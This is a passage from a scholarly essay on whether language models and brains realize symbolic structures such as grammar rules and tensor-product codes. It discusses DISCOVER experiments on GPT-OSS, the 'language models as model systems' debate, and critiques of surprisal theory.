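Suppose the network has just produced J, in cell 21. The next letter should be K, which comes after J in the new question. The rule for this step, ContField, is roughly: if a cell in the new question doesn't start a field, and the symbol and field before it match those of the current cell, copy its symbol and field into the current cell. Cell 18, which holds K, meets the condition, so K replaces J in cell 21. After the last rule, the machine copies the contents of cell 21 into cell 22, and K becomes the next letter of the answer.

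The lower algorithm has no if–then rules. Instead, each cell produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of variable settings. If one cell's key matches another cell's query, its value overwrites the other cell's variables. The compiler turns the condition of ContField into queries and keys, and its action into values:

| Variable | Query of cell 21 | Key of cell 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
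| Region | new question | new question |
| Previous symbol | J | J |
| Previous field | second slot | second slot |
| Index | anything but 0 | 1 |

(The table omits a variable that switches the machine from analysing the prompt to generating the answer.) Everything matches, so cell 21 receives the value of cell 18, which includes the setting "symbol: K".

Numbers appear only at the bottom level. Each variable has its own group of units, one for each possible setting. The unit for the current setting has activation 1 and the others have 0. If J, K and L were the only letters, J would be (1, 0, 0) and K would be (0, 1, 0). To build the query, the weights copy the current cell's symbol into the group for "previous symbol". The network then multiplies corresponding components of a query and a key and adds the products. This gives 1 for J with J and 0 for J with K, so the total over all groups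 shows whether every variable matches. If so, the network doubles the other cell's value and adds it to the current cell's. With J in the current cell and K in the other, the result is (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0). The network then sets the largest activation in each group to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives (0, 1, 0), or K.

Here the realizational reading is true by construction for both the representations and the process. If we replaced J's activations in cell 21 with K's, the network would retrieve L, as ContField requires. This doesn't support the identity reading, because the same analysis also covers codes that spread every variable over all the units, where quite different activations would realize J.

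The network correctly answered all of the first 1,000 prompts in each of four test sets. One set used unfamiliar symbols, and two others had longer slots or more slots than the prompts in the training set for ordinary networks. A small transformer trained on that set scored 99.97% on new prompts of the same kind but less than 1% on the unfamiliar symbols, so it had not learned this program. It had seen those symbols only in prompts that asked it to repeat a single one.

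In the journal version, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) stress that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn. Every computable function has a program in their language, so a transformer exists for any symbolic algorithm, and its existence is no evidence that a language model runs that algorithm. Unlike ordinary transformers, their network attends to one cell at a time instead of averaging over many, and it passes a cell's whole state to the next cell instead of just the symbol. It uses 29 layers, one per rule, whereas trained transformers do the task with far fewer.

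Trained models show some signs of containing similar parts. ContField does the same job as an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. Olsson and others described induction heads in trained transformers in 2022. Smolensky and colleagues also point to a study by Feng and Steinhardt, who gave a language model facts such as "K lives in WA" and "J lives in MD". The model linked each person to the right place by adding the same label to both, much as the programmed network labels all the symbols in a region. Smolensky and colleagues propose a method called DISCOVER for finding out whether a trained model's states have the structure of their program.

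### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Suppose a network reads the list *Q M Z*, stores it in a vector and uses the vector to produce *Z M Q*. DISCOVER tests whether that vector is a tensor product, the sum of fillers bound to roles, apart from a linear transformation. The researcher first decides what the fillers and roles are. The method then learns a vector for each filler *f* and each role *r*, a grid of weights *W* and a constant vector *b*, so that

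*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

comes as close as possible to the network's own vector for each list. For the actual test, the researcher gives the output of this equation to the part of the network that produces the answer. The score is the proportion of new lists for which the whole answer is still correct.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters, which all ten did perfectly. They then tried five role schemes:

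| Role scheme | Role of M in *Q M Z C* | Score when substituted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | second | poor |
| Right-to-left | third from last | almost as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after | at least 99.98% in all ten runs |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | present | very poor |

The equation could easily have failed, as the left-to-right scheme did. With left-to-right roles, the vector for *Q M Z*, minus the vector for *Q S*, plus the vector for *V S*, has to equal the vector for *V M Z*, because the contributions of Q in first position and S in second position cancel. A network need not store lists in a way that satisfies such equations. With right-to-left roles, this particular equality needn't hold, since Q is third from last in *Q M Z* but second from last in *Q S*.

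Right-to-left roles make sense for reversal, but a letter's position from the right in the input is also its position from the left in the output. The same vectors could therefore encode the list the network has read, from right to left, or the list it is about to write, from left to right. Substitution can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The result holds for other networks. Across four architectures, two of them transformers, and three tasks (copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends), the bidirectional scheme averaged above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. It has only 21 roles, compared with 729 for the scheme based on neighbours, so its success isn't due to having more adjustable numbers. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so their original order didn't matter, even the bag-of-words scheme did reasonably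 well. One would expect this if DISCOVER detects order only where the network uses it.

### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it isn't obvious which one might represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that it might be the full stop's vector, because the full stop is the first token at which all the words are available. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences and lists from this vector in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. The decoder was always right for sentences like *The spy helped the poet*. Its accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of nouns and above 50% for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

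The decoder did about as well or better when it received tensor products with suitable roles, which for complex sentences were bidirectional. Roles that gave each word's place in a dependency tree did much worse, even with new decoders trained to output a parse. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full stop's representation mainly encodes word order. The decoder may then compute the parse from that order, as a large probe can. So a tensor product can succeed without containing the structure a linguist would look for.

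This experiment also has a limitation that the one on list reversal did not. The substitution preserves the behaviour of a decoder the researchers added, but the language model itself may never use the full stop's vector as the decoder does.

### Substitution and editing in GPT-OSS

The experiments with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, avoid this problem. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, turning active sentences into passives, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer, except those for text that was the same in every prompt. The model then produced its answer from the replacements.

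The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. In *The spy helped the poet*, the vector for "helped" would contain "the", "spy" and "helped", and the role of "spy" would combine its own position (subject noun) with that of "helped" (verb). When vectors built with these roles replaced GPT-OSS's own, the model did almost as well, with the largest gap being 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, its accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks.

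Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information from several words. But a scheme based only on word order came close to the best one on the language tasks, so substitution alone is weak evidence for syntactic roles.

Edits are a more specific test. If the vector for *Q M Z* is a sum, one can subtract the contribution of "Z in third place" and add that of "U in third place", and the network should behave as if it had read *Q M U*. The same can be done with GPT-OSS, except that one has to edit the vectors of later tokens too. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 in the vectors should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers also moved modifiers from one role to another. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject of *The economists stopped the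 polite tourists* should make the model treat the economists as polite. Such moves worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, was 90.3%.

Changing only the edited word's vector was nearly enough when the edit replaced one word with another, but much less effective when the edit moved a word to a new role. A word's identity therefore seems to be mostly in its own vector, while its role is spread over the vectors of other words as well.

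To separate syntax from word order, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that followed a sentence's structure with edits that followed only its word order. The structural edits nearly always worked. The word-order edits usually failed, although some of them, in sentences with relative clauses, worked between 38% and 53% of the time. The evidence for syntactic roles is good, but word order still seems to play some part.

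These edits are interventions, as in causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search trains its map to make interventions succeed, but DISCOVER trains its equation only to reproduce vectors, so the success of the edits is a separate finding. The equation is also too simple to have learned the whole task. It adds a separate contribution for each number and sign, so GPT-OSS still does most of the computation needed to reach −34.

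The worry is more serious for the language tasks. Much of the difficulty in forming a passive is finding the subject and the object, and the researchers' parser had already done this when it assigned the roles. The edits help address this worry because they start from vectors that GPT-OSS itself produced. If those vectors didn't distinguish subjects from objects in roughly the way the roles do, subtracting one role and adding another should not move an adjective.

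### Combinations that the equation has not seen

A network could pass all these tests without combining fillers and roles in any systematic way. It might have one vector for "cats as subject", an unrelated one for "cats as object", and so on for every noun. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs, such as C in third place, when they fitted the equation, and then tested it on lists that contained those pairs. The network had still seen them in training. If the network stored every pair separately, the other pairs would not help the equation predict the withheld ones.

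Some guesses would still be right. If the pairs for A, C and D in the list *A M C D Q W* are new, the equation can place only M, Q and W. The other three letters can fill the remaining slots in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess succeeds one time in six. The baseline for *n* new pairs is 1/*n*!. This is 100% for one new pair, because only one slot is left, 50% for two and about 0.1% for six. Only lists with several new pairs are therefore informative.

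On those lists, almost all the networks, including the seven language models, scored well above the baseline. The exceptions were the standard transformer that alternated letters from the two ends and GPT-OSS's arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also checked the test on artificial models whose codes they already knew. The equation generalized for the models that combined fillers and roles systematically, but not for the others.

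### Which code, and whose roles

A good fit does not establish which tensor product a network has. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they can fit a network that uses only left-to-right ones. A successful equation has to include what the network's behaviour depends on, but it may include more. McCoy and colleagues also supplied the roles. An earlier version of the method can learn them, but they chose not to use it because they wanted to know how networks represent structure in cases where they already had a good idea of what it was.

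The fit doesn't even show that the code is a tensor product rather than one of its rivals. One rival, Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations*, binds two vectors into one of the same length. For the vectors (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the result is (*ac* + *bd*, *ad* + *bc*). The tensor product has the four components *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*, so a linear transformation can turn it into Plate's version by adding them in pairs. Since DISCOVER includes such a transformation, it will fit both. McCoy and colleagues say that all the major rivals are special cases in this sense. They say they are committed only to what the whole family shares, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results.

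This conclusion is weaker than "the network uses tensor products", but it is enough for the realizational reading of the representations, because there is a stated mapping from structures to vectors, and changing part of the vector usually has the effect of changing the matching part of the structure. As before, the identity reading is unsupported, because a rival code would give the same structure a different vector.

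### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbol systems. *Eliminativists* think theories of the mind can do without symbols, which describe the mind only roughly at best. *Implementationalists* think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued. McCoy and colleagues favour *limitivism*, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realize them only approximately.

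One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time. But an edit can also fail because the equation's estimate of a filler's contribution is slightly wrong, or because the researchers chose the wrong roles. The failures therefore don't measure how far the network departs from a symbol system.

Their other reason is that, for complex sentences, the decoder trained on GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors for full stops was right 71% of the time with those vectors and 96% of the time with the equation's approximations of them. McCoy and colleagues think that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the decoder learned to rely on, and that the equation supplies a clean version. This is plausible, but the equation also has an advantage because it always starts from the correct words, so it restores any word that the model's vector has lost by the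 full stop. The deviations from the clean structure may not be noise either, since McCoy and colleagues suggest that they could help networks with the parts of language that discrete symbols describe badly.

### How the vectors arise

None of this shows how the network builds its vectors or how it gets from them to an answer. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products, and most networks have no operation for doing so. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. DISCOVER's equation goes straight from the words and their roles to the finished vectors, so it leaves out the steps the network takes to build them.

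The indirect realizational reading is therefore safer at present for the processes of trained models. The rule for forming passives describes most of what GPT-OSS does with active sentences, but these experiments don't show whether any sequence of states carries out the rule's steps. Induction heads show that a language model can have a part that works much like one rule of a symbolic program, but not that it has the rest of the program.

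Other findings suggest that a network with systematic representations may still lack a systematic process for producing them. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object, whereas a symbolic rule for objects would apply to any noun. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network systematic vectors for the combinations in its training data without giving it a process for producing such vectors for new combinations. The older word2vec model, which looks up a stored vector for each word, shows how this could happen. Its vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may fit a pattern, but if "queen" had been missing from the training text, the model would have had no way to produce the vector that completes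 the pattern.

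## Symbolic theories as descriptions of the problem or the information used, 2022 to 2026

The linguist's rule for turning an active sentence into a passive could correctly describe the task, or the information GPT-OSS needs to do it, whatever steps the model takes. Several recent authors make claims of this kind about people, networks or both, but they disagree about what the symbolic theory describes and what the states realize.

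### Approximating a symbolic system

When people reason logically, logic may describe only the problem they are solving and not the steps in their heads. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these steps are more like a neural network's, and that they solve the problem extremely well but not perfectly. They favour this explanation for both people and language models. On their view, the states realize a network process, which is linked to the symbolic system by producing results close to those the system defines.

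In a language model, this closeness comes from training, which adjusted the model until its predictions matched text, code and mathematics that people had written. No such process fitted the orbit of Mars to an ellipse. Griffiths and colleagues therefore treat the symbolic system as part of the explanation for the network's behavior.

Errors are one kind of evidence. The argument *All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers* is invalid, but it is much easier to accept than *All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects*, which has the same form. According to Griffiths and colleagues, both people and language models let what they know about the world affect their judgements of validity. A system that only applied rules of inference would treat the two arguments alike, but a symbolic system with an extra rule, such as "don't check arguments whose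 conclusions you already believe", would treat them differently. Errors of this kind therefore don't refute every symbolic account of the process. More specific comparisons are better evidence. In some experiments on learning and combining rules, networks that had practised on many small learning problems matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did.

This view could be wrong in two ways. Researchers might find that a network carries out the rules step by step, in which case the symbolic system would describe the algorithm as well as the problem. Griffiths and colleagues leave room for this, and say that the field still needs a theory of when one system implements another. Alternatively, the network might be approximating a different function from the one the symbolic system describes. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 is an error if its task is to count,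 but is expected if its task is to predict text, where "30" is more common. Which function explains more of the model's behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

### Structures as abstractions from brain states

The philosopher Georges Rey holds that speakers have mental representations *of* noun phrases, but that noun phrases themselves, like Zeus, don't exist. Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, replies that this misreads linguists, who usually use "representation" to mean just a structure. A tree diagram on a page represents a structure in a speaker's mind, but that structure doesn't represent anything further. The symbol T, for tense, names something in the brain under an abstract description. Adger compares it to "hydrogen" and "valence", terms with which chemists described matter at one level while physicists explained it at another.

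In Adger's view, unlike that of Griffiths and colleagues, brain states realize the grammar's structures and don't merely approximate their effects. This view is closer to the realizational reading, but Adger says nobody yet knows how the structures correspond to brain states. The candidates Adger mentions are properties of neurons, the insides of cells and electrical rhythms.

Adger explains how the structures connect with sounds and with what speakers do. English speakers reject *Which woman did you wonder when left?*, although its intended meaning is easy to state (which woman is such that you wondered when she left?). On Adger's account, the listener first matches the sounds to stored words, each with its grammatical features. The grammar then has to build a structure in which "which woman" is both the subject of "left" and the first phrase of the question. The grammar allows a phrase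 to occupy positions on both sides of a clause boundary only if it also occupies the clause's edge, and "when" is already there. The grammar therefore can't build the structure, and the listener rejects the sentence.

The step from sounds to features is *transduction*, the conversion of a physical signal into an internal structure. Adger cites a 2013 study in which language areas of premature babies' brains responded strongly to the difference between [b] and [g], but not to the acoustically much larger difference between male and female voices. In rats the pattern was reversed. This is some evidence that features of speech sounds correspond to distinct brain states before a child has learned any language. It doesn't show the same for T or for clause boundaries.

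If speakers accepted the sentence about the woman, that would be evidence against the rule about clause edges, but not against the claim that grammatical structures are abstractions from brain states, because the brain could also realize a different rule. That claim is hard to test while the relation between the structures and the brain remains so unspecified. If researchers failed to find T in electrical rhythms, they could still look for it inside cells.

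### Merge as a device for finding features

An anti-realist about merge avoids this problem by not expecting to find merge in the brain. Mallory presents such a view as an interpretation of what linguists have been doing, without fully endorsing it. On this view, merge could build sentences, but the brain doesn't use it to do so. Merge is useful only for helping linguists work out the features of words, as it does for Stabler's parser. The brain contains those features and a parser that uses them in some other way.

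On this view, the states realize a parsing process and a store of information, as at Peacocke's level 1.5. They are linked to the grammar by the conditional that if merge operated on words with these features, it would generate the structures of the language. Mallory says that when humans evolved the "capacity for merge", they evolved a way of organizing information for which this conditional is true. Adger makes the stronger claim that whole structures, and not only the features of words, are configurations of the mind.

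Chomsky once compared the expressions a grammar generates to the possible paths of Halley's Comet. An astronomer can talk about the set of such paths without adding anything to the solar system. Mallory finds the comparison misleading if merge is supposed to be a real operation. The comet follows one of its possible paths, but a grammar's derivations don't describe anything the speaker might do. Nor does anyone describe a comet as a device for listing its paths. Another difficulty is that linguists often say the structures a grammar generates connect sound with meaning, and structures that nothing generates could hardly do that. Mallory thinks these objections lose their force if merge is only a tool for building theories.

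The philosopher John Collins, whom Mallory quotes, states the anti-realist position more strongly. For Collins, a system is a computer if "only a computational theory is adequate for its explanation", whether or not anyone can pick out states that realize the computation. Failing to find such states would therefore not be evidence against the theory, though a better non-computational explanation would be.

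The version with features is easier to test. If experiments showed that listeners rely on features designed for efficient parsing rather than those that merge requires, merge would have been a poor guide to what the brain stores. The view also creates a problem for linguists' debate over whether merge always joins two separate items or can also attach one item to two structures at once. If merge isn't a process, two versions of it that require the same features of words would seem to be equivalent as descriptions of the mind. Mallory doubts that the anti-realist has an easy answer to this.

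### Language models as model systems

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) propose that linguists can use language models as "model systems", much as biologists study influenza in ferrets to learn about influenza in people. They don't think the models replace linguistic theory. They argue that with enough data on performance, one can infer an underlying formal structure of a brain or a network, as linguists already do when they infer a grammar from people's judgements.

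GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. Experimenters therefore control for such differences by comparing matched pairs of sentences, as in BLiMP.

The article appeared with 25 commentaries. In one, *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026), the linguist Philip Resnik objects that a model's parts and relations must correspond to those of the thing it models, and he looks for this correspondence at each of Marr's levels. The implementation level plainly has none, since the field progressed by giving up on biological detail.

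At the algorithmic level, Futrell and Mahowald rely on *convergence*, the idea that systems that solve the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Biologists chose ferrets to study influenza because they already knew that ferrets' lungs work like ours, and nobody has comparable evidence about language models. Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists within a year, and sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours.

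Resnik isn't satisfied with the computational level either. Evolution modifies what already exists, so the language system may not fit a single elegant theory of what it computes. Anyone who proposes such a theory must still connect it to real-time processes in specialized parts of the brain. Resnik is happy for researchers to use language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is, since this doesn't require the models to resemble people.

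In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald replied to the commentaries that they would be eager to study the aliens. By analogy, dolphin scientists who suddenly had access to sharks with easily examined brains would learn what catching prey requires and which of their assumptions about it were wrong. They also have more confidence in convergence than Resnik, who thinks that language, unlike vision, breaks down into very different subproblems. They cite evidence that people handle sounds, syntax and meaning together.

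The answer about sharks is a good reason to study language models, but it abandons the comparison with ferrets. Studying sharks would teach the dolphin scientists about possible ways to catch prey, and little about how echolocation works. That is enough for a "proof of concept", Futrell and Mahowald's other description of language models. A model system in the biologists' sense requires a shared mechanism, and Futrell and Mahowald agree that it is still unknown whether language models and people share one.

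Futrell and Mahowald's own account of linguistic structure doesn't require a shared mechanism. They borrow the idea of a *real pattern* from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if it helps to explain and predict what a system does, even if it corresponds to no single mechanism inside. Dennett's example is belief. You have long believed that the moon is not made of cheese, but you had probably never thought about it, so it's unlikely that anything in your head stood for that belief in particular. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that the objects of linguistic theory are real in this sense in both brains and networks.

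This is a very permissive form of the indirect reading. The states realize something messy and distributed, and their only link to the grammar is that it predicts what the system does. It would count against this reading if the grammar predicted no more than a simpler description, such as "make the verb agree with the nearest noun". Futrell and Mahowald also expect that interpretability research will often give no clear answer about which algorithm a model uses.

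### Whose surprisal?

*Surprisal theory*, a symbolic-era theory of reading, shows how a computational description can lose its content. It holds that the effort of reading a word rises in proportion to the word's *surprisal*, which is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has 5 bits.

John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, using probabilities from an explicit grammar. After *The horse raced past the barn*, most of the probability belongs to structures in which "raced" is the main verb. If the next word, "fell", eliminates possibilities that together had 31/32 of the probability, its surprisal is 5 bits. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes surprisal theory as a computational-level hypothesis that is neutral about algorithms,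 but adds that the theory may contain hidden assumptions about them. Hale, for example, assumed a parser that tracks all possible structures at once.

Researchers now usually take the probabilities from a language model, and often treat different models as interchangeable. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues object that anyone who picks a model has also picked an algorithm. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa on sentences that people had completed, such as *The baby's face puckered when she ate something*. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. (No model's correlation with people's answers exceeded about 0.45.)

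They then used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's last step, the one that turns a state into word probabilities, to the states of earlier layers. In Pythia, people's completions became gradually more probable from layer to layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, their probability changed sharply just before the output. The models' own top ten predictions also differed. Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of brackets and symbols, GPT-2's were largely words throughout, and RoBERTa's began as words, became fragments in the middle layers and then became words again.

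These results show that the three models store information in different forms before reaching similar answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use one table of numbers both to read words in and to write them out, whereas Pythia uses two. The last step may therefore be unable to read Pythia's early states, whatever they contain. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this explains the brackets.

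Even a real difference in algorithms might not matter. In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) replies that the argument would count against every measurement of a computational quantity, since any such measurement has to use some algorithm. A sum read off a binary register is still a sum. But arithmetic determines the correct sum, whereas surprisal theory does not determine which of two language models is right when they give a word different probabilities.

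Cotterell makes this gap the basis of a proof. For almost any pattern of reading difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisal fits it perfectly. Suppose that only three words can follow *The cat sat on the*, and that some peculiar reader finds "xylophone" the easiest of them. To construct the model, raise 2 to the power of minus each difficulty, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

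| Next word | Difficulty | 2 to minus the difficulty | Probability | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xylophone | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| mat | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 2 |
| chair | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 2 |

Difficulty is now exactly surprisal plus 2. The theory allows such a constant, which can differ between contexts, so it fits this reader as well as any other. The only condition is a mild one on how hard it may be to reach the end of a sentence.

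Language models usually underestimate how hard people find garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell." As Cotterell describes it, the 2026 "existence proof" trained models further on people's reading times for such sentences until the models' surprisal reproduced the difficulty. The retrained models still failed to reproduce the known difference in difficulty between two kinds of relative clause.

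Cotterell thinks the theory used to be testable because researchers assumed the right probabilities were those of the text people write. If so, better models of text should predict reading times better. They did at first, but in 2023 Oh and Schuler found that beyond a certain size, larger models predict reading times worse. Others attribute this to using only the models' final layers. Cotterell proposes choosing the language model for reasons unrelated to reading times, such as what is known about human memory. Some researchers already compute surprisal from a partly forgotten context, and one such theory made successful new predictions about sentences with nested clauses. Cotterell thinks this only partly solves the problem, because the underlying model was still GPT-2, which researchers did not choose for its resemblance to human readers.

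For example, in 2025 the curators of a popular set of reading times discovered that they had misaligned the times by one word. By then, many studies had used the data and reported a good fit with surprisal. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what those studies were measuring if the fit was good even when the times were matched to the wrong words.

### Is the indirect reading empty?

The same objection applies to the indirect reading in general. If a grammar correctly specifies which sentences English speakers accept, any system that accepts the same sentences fits the grammar, whatever happens inside it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. A grammar of English would describe Blockhead's output as well as it describes ours. Saying that a system's states realize "something that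 the grammar characterizes" may therefore mean only that the system produces good English.

One reply is that a grammar also makes predictions about new sentences. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe models trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs. These models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, which a grammatical rule would predict but a record of familiar word pairs would not.

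Predictions about new sentences, together with a system's size, can even rule out some mechanisms. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million sentences like *dogs chase cats*, and joining any two of them with "and" gives 10¹⁶ longer ones. A model with a trillion weights has only one weight for every 10,000 of these longer sentences, so if it handles nearly all of them correctly, it isn't Blockhead and must exploit regularities that many sentences share. But this doesn't show which regularities the model uses, or in what order, because a parser that uses a grammar and one that uses its cover would both handle the sentences correctly.

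Learning provides a second kind of evidence. Critics of language models compare them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which explain no orbit because they can be made to fit any orbit. If networks could learn any language equally easily, their success with English would be similarly uninformative. Julie Kallini and others, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 by training models on altered versions of English that break the usual patterns of human languages. By Futrell and Mahowald's account, every altered version was harder to learn than English, although two of the commentators think the results show this for only two versions. The result suggests that the models' way of learning suits human languages to some degree, but it is little evidence about the states of a trained model while it reads a sentence. Studying those states requires finer patterns, such as Evans's test of whether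 someone who learns a new word can immediately understand it in every sentence.

Errors can reveal more about the process, as with the two cash registers that lose a carry. We can use the theory of addition to identify a wrong total, but we need the binary procedure to predict that it will be off by a power of two. Errors therefore support an indirect reading only if its defender specifies what the states realize instead of the symbolic system, because "some network process" is too vague to predict any particular error.

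The last reply concerns the information a process requires. A system in the same state after *The keys to the cabinet* and after *The key to the cabinet* would have to continue both in the same way. The first requires "are" and the second "is", so the states must differ. This holds for every mechanism, so a description of the task alone does imply something about the states.

This implies little, because a transformer keeps a vector for each earlier word, and the difference between "keys" and "key" is enough to meet the requirement even if no state records that the subject is plural. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment as evidence that a model does record and use this information. The model did worse at agreement after information about singular and plural was erased from its activations. The edits with DISCOVER provide the same kind of evidence for the roles of adjectives.

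Such experiments give real content to an indirect reading of the theory, but they do so by establishing a direct reading of part of it. If they succeeded for all the features that merge requires, the network's states would realize those features in the ordinary sense, and only merge itself would lack a counterpart. The version Mallory describes is therefore the easiest to defend against the charge of emptiness. Griffiths and colleagues can meet the charge to the extent that they name a particular network process and derive its errors. The appeal to real patterns is the least informative about states. It can still describe correctly what a system does, and such a description is needed to call anything the system does a mistake, but a Blockhead with a large enough lookup table would satisfy it too.
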